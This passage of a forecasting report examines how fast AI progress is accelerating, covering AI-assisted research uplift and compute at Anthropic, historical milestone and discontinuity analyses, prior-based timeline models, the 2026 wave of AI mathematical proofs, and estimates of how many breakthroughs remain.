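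These figures help date AI's contribution. By Kwa's formula, the code output of late 2025 implies a labour uplift of about 1.6, which speeds up total progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. AI coding help therefore could not have caused most of a doubling of the pace at that stage, which agrees with METR's view that other factors were important. An uplift of 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026 would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. If METR is right that the pace had doubled by October and that AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution must have kept growing over the summer or come partly from something other than code.

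The uplift may well have grown. Anthropic's staff reported a 4x uplift in March and a 12x uplift in October. If they exaggerated by the same factor each time, the true uplift tripled, and Kwa's figure of 2.5x would become 7.5x. But the questions and methods differed between the two reports, so the tripling is only slightly better evidence than the 12x figure.

### Computation for experiments

Coding is only part of research, and much of the rest is hard to speed up. In April, Anthropic described the acceleration as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days but still wait just as long for the training run, and running more experiments doesn't guarantee that any of them will succeed.

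More chips relieve part of that bottleneck, and this complicates METR's attribution to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training. But a company also uses computation for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computation to test them with. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt that is close to Cotra's:

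software progress ∝ L^0.55 × X^0.45

If labour and experiments both grow by a factor K, progress speeds up by K. In Cotra's example, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour if experiments grow no faster than before, but only three times if experiments triple too. Faster growth in experiments would make METR's doubling compatible with an uplift close to Kwa's estimate, and nobody would need to be working ten times faster.

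The formula also divides the credit differently. Labour contributes 55% of the gain and experiments 45%, so METR's 80% splits into 44% for AI and 36% for computation. The calculation assumes that Anthropic can buy as much extra computation as it wants at a constant price. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that Tadepalli accepts that this assumption is probably false. If prices rise as the company buys more, it will buy less, and more of the credit goes to AI. But the cost of additional computation would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling to restore AI's share to 80%.

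METR may have credited AI with the extra experiments, since they would have been less useful without it. How to assign that credit is largely an accounting choice when measuring past progress. It matters more for forecasts, because a model can speed up the writing of its successor's code without increasing the supply of chips.

Kaplan's post attributes most of the recent gains to algorithms, but also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if computation helps mainly through the experiments that produce better algorithms, and less through larger final training runs. Kwa notes that computation is tripling every year. In Greenblatt's formula, this increases the total input to research about 1.6-fold a year even if labour stays the same.

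If chips are the main constraint, the loop can run only as fast as Anthropic can buy them or divert them from other uses. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

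## Reading the pace from past milestones

Benchmark scores and company records cover only a few years of AI progress. For a longer view, some forecasters list important achievements with their dates and check whether the gaps between them are getting shorter. If milestones fall in 1990, 2000 and 2005, the gaps are ten years and then five, so the rate doubles from 0.1 milestones a year to 0.2. But the result depends on who chose the milestones, when they chose them and what they counted as one milestone.

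### Kurzweil's shrinking gaps

The best-known chart of this kind is "Countdown to Singularity", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 2005. For each milestone from the origin of life to modern computers, it shows how long ago it happened and how long the next one took to arrive. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. *The 21st Century Singularity* describes this pattern as a hyperbola, so the rate of milestones becomes infinite at a finite date. A related article, *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converts the gaps into milestones per year, which makes the acceleration easier to analyse.

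Extending such a curve soon gives strange results. Suppose one doubling of the pace takes just under 14 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The fifteenth doubling then takes less than eight hours, and all fifteen take about 27 years. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* gives these figures and calls the result a "palpable absurdity". In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a blogger extended Kurzweil's chart and found that the Singularity should already be arriving, about 40 years ahead of Kurzweil's own date. Kurzweil replied that extending a chart with two logarithmic axes isn't valid, and that a forecast needs a linear time axis and evidence that the trend won't level off. By that rule, the milestone chart can't be used to forecast dates, though it can still illustrate Kurzweil's argument.

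A more basic objection is that people remember recent events in finer detail. Suppose important inventions had arrived at a constant rate for a thousand years, but the person compiling the list remembers only those from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps are then 500, 250 and 125 years, which looks like steady acceleration. The chart's design also makes progress appear to accelerate. The next milestone has to come before the present, so an event from 100 years ago can't be followed by a gap of more than 100 years, and gaps near the present are always short.

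Kurzweil also plotted 15 lists from different sources. That guards against one person's odd choices, but not against a bias that all the compilers share. Lists written long ago would provide a better check. If a list from 1900 shows milestones crowding towards 1900, the crowding comes at least partly from people remembering recent events better.

Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose milestones Kurzweil used, became one of the critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) says he kept his distance from Kurzweil's followers because they "sounded nonscientific". His own milestones depend heavily on the compiler's choices. He explains that each date is generally the average of a cluster of events, which is why some events, such as an asteroid collision, appear too recent. Moving one event into a neighbouring cluster would change the gaps on both sides.

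Modis also objects to the extrapolation in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, arguing that natural growth always follows an S-curve and that the growth still to come is only about ten times what has already happened. This is a reasonable warning against infinite rates, but it is little help in forecasting AI over the next few years, because a tenfold gain could still take AI past human level.

### How often technologies jump

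AI Impacts, a research group, approached history from the other direction. Its researchers looked for sudden leaps in measured quantities such as bridge length, so nobody had to decide which events were important enough to be milestones. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a leap as

jump in years = (new level − previous level) / earlier yearly rate − years since the previous level

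If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years passed, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the researchers made the same calculation with growth rates. They called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain ones. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. These are some of the largest:

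| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

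The 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers searched for jumps. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities* points out that the figure covers only candidates that had already passed two rounds of selection.

The size of a jump also depends on what is measured and which curve is used for the past trend. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

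A sudden jump in one measure can come from steady progress in another. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' first plane could reach about 30 miles an hour. If it had had the range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. The first plane to cross non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

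A jump often comes with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace treats this association as a quick observation that needs checking, but it gives some support to forecasters who think reasoning models started a faster trend rather than causing a single jump.

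Neither of the AI trends in the study had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts (2015) found no such jump in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet made it much more accurate in 2012, although the earlier image recognition trend covered only two years. This is weak reassurance against sudden progress. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a factor of about 145,000. A model could go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person 70 working years without exceeding the ten-year threshold.

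Large jumps were also more common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship (11 of 16), than in those that measured overall performance (none of six). One celebrated achievement in AI can therefore be a poor guide to a broad index such as the ECI.

### Measuring the steady gains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) tried to measure ordinary improvement in software for logic puzzles, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and roughly half of that gain came from faster hardware. Go programs improved by about one stone, the game's unit of handicap, each year. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year.

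Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. Better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. Grace warns that these figures may be too high for algorithms in general, because people tend to report on problems where progress was fast, and easily measured qualities often improve faster than others. In logic puzzles, surveys that chose problems after the fact showed much faster progress than competitions did.

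Smooth past progress also gave little warning of what followed. Grace found that accuracy in many machine-learning tasks was rising ever more slowly, with some recent exceptions in computer vision. AI Impacts later added a note that progress in machine learning had sped up since 2013. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) drew on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers because they thought earlier claims about algorithms rested on too little data or too few problems.

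### What decades without success imply

Human-level AI is itself a milestone that hasn't happened yet. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what someone should conclude from that fact alone. Davidson treats each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, the estimated chance of success in the next year is

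P = 1/(N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success in the first year, as judged before any attempts, and v controls how fast failures lower the estimate. A larger v means more confidence in the starting guess. With N = 2 and v = 1, the formula becomes Laplace's rule of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of events that have never happened. After 64 years of failure, it gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance over the 16 years to 2036. But it also implies an absurdly high 50% chance that researchers would succeed in their first year.

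Davidson prefers N = 300, based on how long ambitious research projects and other comparable efforts have taken. The estimate after 64 failures is then 1/364. The chance of another 16 failures is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 96%

so the chance of success by 2036 is about 4%. Sixty-four years of failure reduced the yearly estimate by less than a fifth, so anyone who considers success by 2036 very unlikely must mostly be relying on a belief that the problem was extremely hard to begin with.

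Counting attempts by growth in computation instead of by years raises the 4% to 15%, because computation was growing quickly. Davidson combines several versions into an overall estimate of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary on LessWrong, calls the method "useless" because nobody can say what a first attempt is or give it a sensible probability. That seems too harsh, since Davidson offers only a starting point, but the answer does depend largely on the initial guess.

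The method deliberately leaves out how capable AI has become. If human-level AI doesn't arrive in 2026, the calendar version will have 70 failures instead of 64, and its yearly estimate will have dropped from 1/364 to 1/370, regardless of what AI learned to do in those six years. The method therefore can't detect acceleration in capability, although the computation version responds to faster growth in inputs.

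### Testing a cluster of milestones

Chance alone can make progress look as if it is accelerating when the list of milestones is short. Suppose ten milestones fall in a period, with three in the first half and seven in the second. If the rate is constant and the milestones are independent, each is equally likely to fall in either half, like a coin toss. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, 176 have at least seven heads (120 have seven, 45 have eight, 10 have nine and one has ten). So even at a constant rate, seven or more of the ten milestones would fall in the second half about 17% of the time.

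The same proportions are stronger evidence of acceleration when there are more milestones. If the rate is constant, the chance that at least 14 of 20 milestones fall in the second half is about 6%, and the chance that at least 28 of 40 do is about 0.8%. Ten milestones are also too few to detect most real changes. If the rate doubles halfway through, each milestone has a two-thirds chance of falling in the second half, but at least 8 of 10 fall there only 30% of the time.

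The test also assumes that the analyst chose the list of milestones and the period before looking at the dates. Starting the period just before a busy stretch, or ending it just after one, makes the result meaningless. Using milestones whose dates forecasters had predicted largely avoids this problem.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

AI produced a striking run of mathematical results between February and July 2026. In January, the mathematician Daniel Litt had put AI at about the level of a contest problem, a view that The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes as obsolete by May. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February, models solved more than half of ten research questions that mathematicians had chosen for a test. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that had been open since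 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In July, AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Roytburg (2026) describes the reaction in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

Larger results followed in the autumn:

- **September:** OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Awan (2026) recounts in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*
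- **6 October:** OpenAI released 372 results at once. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* and which shows that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate.
- **8 November:** The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced an AI proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).
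- **20 November:** Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, adds that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day.
- **23 November:** Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.
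- **24 November:** OpenAI proved exactly how fast the time needed to multiply large tables of numbers must grow with their size, the subject of Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release included solutions to 90 of a list of 500 leading open problems. Mathematicians would have needed about 30 years to solve that many at the rate implied by Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. Bergal estimated that half of notable conjectures remain open after 117 years, so each has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, and mathematicians would solve about three a year from a list of 500. The comparison is loose, because AI systems ranked the 500 problems, while Bergal used conjectures that people remembered well enough to put on Wikipedia.

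That comparison shows a huge change since the time when only people worked on these problems. It doesn't show whether the pace rose during the autumn, and the clustering test doesn't settle that either. The midpoint of September to November is 16 October. If the October release counts as one milestone and the two results of 20 November count separately, two milestones fall in the first half and five in the second. At a constant rate, at least five of the seven would fall in the second half 23% of the time. Counting all 372 October results separately gives 373 in the first half and five in the second, which would look like a collapse. Release dates also create clusters that have little to do with when the work was done. The file containing the Unique Games proof is dated 23 September, but OpenAI published it with hundreds of others two weeks later.

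Steady improvement can produce a burst of solutions if many problems are similarly difficult. Of 100 open problems, for example, 2 might need a model at level five, 5 need level six, 15 need level seven, 40 need level eight, 28 need level nine and 10 need level ten. If models gain exactly one level a month, they solve 2, 5, 15, 40, 28 and then 10 problems. The monthly count rises twentyfold and then falls, although the models improve at a constant rate. Progress on a problem doesn't appear in the record until a model solves it, since an almost complete proof doesn't count as a solution.

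The order of events gives some evidence of this. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of them. Some later landmarks arrived in stages. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain points, called zeros, lie exactly on a line. Mathematicians had long known that the zeros lie within 1/2 of the line, and AI had reduced that distance to 3/8 before the full proof, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI proved half of the multiplication result in October and the other half in November.

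A model that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, as well as typical Erdős problems has probably improved a lot. But problems that differ greatly in difficulty for people may differ much less for AI, as Fithian found for METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. Aaronson (2026) had already written in September, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, that the signs of powerful AI had accelerated over the summer. The proofs are strong evidence of how capable AI has become, but an expert's sense that progress is speeding up doesn't show whether AI is improving faster or has risen steadily past a threshold.

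More attempts also produce more solutions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, a company can try thousands of problems that nobody had given to earlier models. The 372 results amount to about 9% of the problems posed, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The success rate depends on which problems a company chooses, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the model got worse.

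The roughly 3,600 unsolved problems could provide a better measure of pace than the solved ones. If OpenAI gave each new model the same problems and the same amount of computation, the results wouldn't depend on changes in effort or on which successes people remember. Even then, the number of solutions could rise because many of the problems are about equally hard, so the test would also need problems whose difficulty for AI had been estimated beforehand.

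## Estimating how many breakthroughs remain

A forecaster who knows exactly how fast AI is improving still can't predict when it will reach human level without knowing how much is missing. Better versions of today's methods may be enough. If they aren't, the date depends on breakthroughs, meaning new ideas that a later capability requires, and benchmark trends are a poor guide to when those will come.

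### Counting past insights

In about 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, approached the problem by counting. It listed the technical insights behind current AI with their dates. *More Insight Timelines*, a short forum post, notes that the list goes back to China's Han dynasty. Epoch AI later reviewed several forecasting models and described how this one turns insights into dates:

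1. The user chooses a probability distribution for the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found. The user can set this directly or choose a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that the total is enormous.
2. A straight line through the discoveries since 1945 gives the rate at which insights arrive. Only discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM count. The LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text one piece at a time.
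3. For each possible total, the number of missing insights divided by the rate gives an arrival date. Weighting these dates by their probabilities gives the chance of success by any year.

The arithmetic is easy once someone supplies the total. Suppose researchers found 20 insights in 60 years, or one every three years:

| Share already found | Insights still needed | Wait at the same rate | Wait at twice the rate |
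|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| 50% | 20 | 60 years | 30 years |
| 20% | 80 | 240 years | 120 years |
| 4% | 480 | 1,440 years | 720 years |

Doubling the pace halves the wait, but the wait in the bottom row is 96 times as long as in the top row. This estimate therefore depends much more on the assumed total number of breakthroughs, which nobody can observe, than on whether progress is accelerating.

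Epoch AI's summary of the model, which may include interpolated figures, gives a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The median is later than the year 3000. A simplified version of the calculation shows where such low numbers come from. Suppose insights have arrived at a constant rate for A years, and the chance that researchers have found less than a share x of the total is x^α. The chance that they find the rest within T years is then

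P = 1 − (A/(A + T))^α

If A is 73, the number of years from 1945 to 2018, an α of 0.22 gives chances of 3%, 8% and 15% for the same three dates. But that α also implies an even chance that researchers had found less than about 4% of the insights. If we keep the same history of discoveries but set α to 1, which makes every share of insights found equally likely, the chances rise to 14%, 30% and 53%.

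Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five forecasting models and gave this one an average of 3%. Its straight-line extrapolation is also questionable, because progress could slow if researchers found the easy insights first, or speed up if a larger and better-funded field finds new ones faster.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a shorter list, with six landmarks on the way to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. If human-level AI needs two more landmarks, they would take about 23 years at the average rate since the 1950s, but only seven or eight at the rate since 2010. The recent rate is probably too high because, as with Kurzweil's milestones,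 people remember recent ideas in finer detail.

The blog's more useful point is that a "new paradigm" can be a large or a small change. It compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree, where two species may share a recent ancestor or a very distant one. A system that kept the transformer but learned continuously would inherit almost everything on the list, while one that abandoned deep learning would inherit very little.

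Even a complete break with current methods might not take much research. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a new kind of AI could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of research. The essay acknowledges that this view is unusual and that language models developed very differently. It estimates that crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research in the scenario *AI 2027*. Two people who agree that one breakthrough remains could therefore still disagree by a factor of 100,000 about how much work it requires.

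### A few large advances or many small ones

Counting also treats every insight as equally important. For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that one algorithmic advance was far larger than the rest. Older evidence had suggested that equal weighting was a reasonable simplification. Grace found that algorithms mostly improve in small steps, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) drew on that finding.

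They started from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms had cut the computation needed to get the same pretraining result by a factor of 22,000. To find the sources of that gain, they took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of 2. Multiplying their individual gains gives a predicted total of 21.7 relative to an LSTM, but the measured gain with all of them in place was only 7.9, because the improvements overlap. Published estimates for three things the researchers didn't test, including better data, raise the total to about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

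Their explanation is that some ideas become more valuable as developers use more computation. They trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and compared how quickly each type improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Improvements to the transformer since 2017 had no such effect, as a version without them gained from extra computation at almost the same rate as a modern one.

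Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The second row refers to a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers should increase the size of the network and the amount of training text in equal proportion. The calculation assumes that developers had previously followed a rule that put too much of any extra computation into larger networks, though nobody knows how many did.

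A single idea can therefore produce years of smooth algorithmic progress, so a smooth curve is no evidence that breakthroughs arrive steadily. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing even without new ideas after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The efficiency of successively larger models of this kind rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but shows no yearly progress when measured against an ordinary transformer, because they are always about twice as efficient as one.

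The exact percentages are less certain than that general point. The largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" from such small experiments. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. Even the full 3,360-fold gain is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it was meant to explain. The study also covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

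It also didn't test training data, which may matter more than most changes to the network. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

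This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results, because the 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison begins after the largest change. Together, the two experiments suggest one very large advance in architecture followed by many modest ones, with data contributing most of the later gains in efficiency. However, Patel and Han think better recipes helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, which small experiments can't measure. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones.

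If this picture is right, a trend line is a reasonable guide to improvements in data, which can probably continue in small steps for some time. But if human-level AI needs another change as large as the transformer, there is only one recent example, which gives forecasters almost no basis for estimating how long the next will take.

### What researchers think is missing

In April 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as the remaining gaps, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). People learn from an experience and apply the lesson elsewhere, but a model doesn't normally update its knowledge when given new information. It may also solve a difficult mathematics problem and then fail at elementary logic. 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Hassabis,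 adds that letting a model read more text at once won't solve the memory problem. Agents also have to consolidate what they learn without forgetting what they already knew.

Hassabis has nevertheless moved his expected dates quickly. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be 5 to 10 years away. By May 2026 he was talking about 2030 or possibly earlier. In October he said 2028 or 2029, which suggests that a researcher can believe several important pieces are missing and still expect all of them within three years. 24matins attributes the change in his dates partly to progress in AI agents.

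His standard for AGI is demanding, too. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes an "Einstein test" that Hassabis proposed in February. Developers would give an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and see whether it could work out Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity, without hints. This tests original thought better than a benchmark of known answers does, but most skilled people would fail it, so AI could reach human level in this report's sense without passing it. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1901 than developers now use for training, and the model might fail for lack of data.

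Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, works on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop. LeCun (2026), in the journal *Daedalus*, explains that once a system can predict what an intervention would do, a computer can search for interventions that produce a desired result, such as a chemical compound with a particular property. Everyday planning could work in much the same way, with the system comparing the predicted results of different actions before choosing one.

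Leaders at two other companies put less emphasis on missing pieces. Super Intelligence Blog's *Insights from the Frontier* reports a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would replace software engineers within months and that AGI would follow within a few years. AGI would come from AI that builds better AI, so people wouldn't have to identify every gap in advance. Pachocki's essay on pretraining loss emphasises better compression. Both men lead work at companies that sell these systems, which is a reason for some caution about their views.

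Researchers outside those companies were much more doubtful in early 2025. A panel report by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI research, included a survey of 475 people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% of them thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the gaps the panel identified: long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. Most of these are close to Hassabis's concerns.

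The 76% is easy to overinterpret. Live Science describes the question as about scaling up large language models, whereas van der Weij, in a LessWrong post, describes it as about scaling "current approaches", which is broader. Neither version covers how many new ideas AI needs or how soon they might come, so someone who expected two modest improvements by 2028 and someone who expected a century of fundamental research could both answer "very unlikely". Van der Weij also notes that 67% of respondents worked in academia and only 19% in companies, so few of them would have seen unreleased models.

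### Gaps that closed without a new paradigm

The panel published its list in March 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate of the longest time horizon had risen from about an hour to at least 16 hours. Completing a software task of that length takes a fair amount of planning, so developers have closed at least part of the planning gap. As far as outsiders can tell, they did this by improving base models and using more reinforcement learning, without replacing the transformer.

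Reinforcement learning shows how hard breakthroughs are to count. The technique is decades old, but in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that it began to work well for language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough. A model learns from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce no reward. If better pretraining raises its success rate to one in 50, the same method produces about 20 successes in a thousand attempts, which gives the model something to learn from.

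The arrival of reasoning models could be classed as a breakthrough in reinforcement learning, data or scale. Millidge sees elements of both new algorithms and better data. The same advance could count as one breakthrough, three or none, depending on how finely one divides it, and that choice would directly change the result of any model that counts insights.

An idea's importance may also become clear only years later. At the smallest scales that Gundlach and colleagues tested, switching from an LSTM to a transformer looked useful, but there was no sign of a gain of several hundred times. Similarly, Epoch AI argues that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have wasted computation, although the same idea was very valuable at the scale of GPT-4. Some of the "remaining" breakthroughs may therefore already be in published papers but not yet tried on a large enough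 model. But Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

The last breakthroughs may even be impossible to identify. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks whether the path to AGI will contain any "aha" moments or be a long grind with no identifiable key insights. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect a grind. AI developers can train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it, so they can improve it by rapid trial and error without a mature theory of why it works. Practical and ethical limits rule out this approach in medicine.

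Current methods may still be insufficient. Reasoning and planning both improved on tasks that a computer can check quickly. Continual learning may be different, because a developer can't find out whether a model learns well from experience without letting it do real work, perhaps for weeks or months. Even the best models also fail to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which suggests that something important is still missing. This could be a new idea or more training on that kind of work.

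### When AI looks for the missing ideas

AI could increase the rate of discovery. In the earlier illustration, with five insights missing and one arriving every three years, doubling the rate cut the wait from 15 years to 7.5. But AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose each insight takes two years to think of and one year to test in a large training run. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, each insight takes 1.2 years and all five take 6 years, 5 of which are spent on testing.

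The extent to which training computation limits discovery depends on the kind of idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that capability depends on more than effective compute, because past algorithmic progress mostly benefited large training runs. A tenfold improvement in algorithms is therefore not always worth as much as ten times the training computation. The paper considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computation to use them. If algorithms and computation both start at a level of 100, raising algorithms to 1,000 has no effect until computation grows as well. In that case, even if a million AI researchers invented the successor to the transformer, it would not improve capability until more chips were available.

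The truth is probably somewhere in between. By Kaplan's account of their training, recent Claude models improved a great deal without a matching increase in computation, which counts against the extreme version. Epoch AI had noticed something similar, and thought better data explained it more easily than scaling old ideas did.

Automated researchers may also be able to help soonest with data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could test by training small models on different datasets and comparing the results. However, the supply of good text and practice tasks could then become a limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take decades to collect. It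 concludes that such shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration but be unlikely to stop it.

The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 show that AI can find ideas that people had missed for a very long time. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because someone can check a proof without building anything. Testing a new way of training AI may take a developer months and a large share of its chips for a single attempt. Epoch AI considers a runaway loop less likely because of this bottleneck, but doesn't rule it out. An AI that was good at predicting which small experiments would succeed at large scale would solve much of the problem. This skill is close to the research judgement that Anthropic described in April as improving more slowly than engineering.

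## Asking experts how fast the field is moving

Researchers who can't say which ideas are missing may still be able to judge how far their own fields have come. The economist Robin Hanson, who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, began collecting such judgements in 2012 (*AI Progress Estimate*). He asked experts he met at conferences how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the past 20 years, and whether progress had noticeably sped up. They had to judge the subfield as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because a definition chosen with hindsight could include only the successes.

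By 2017 Hanson had answers from about 15 people, most of them between 5% and 10%. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar gave less than 1% for robotic grasping. In the subfield of constraint satisfaction, computers had already passed people 20 years before. The early answers Hanson received suggested that, at current rates, AI probably had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

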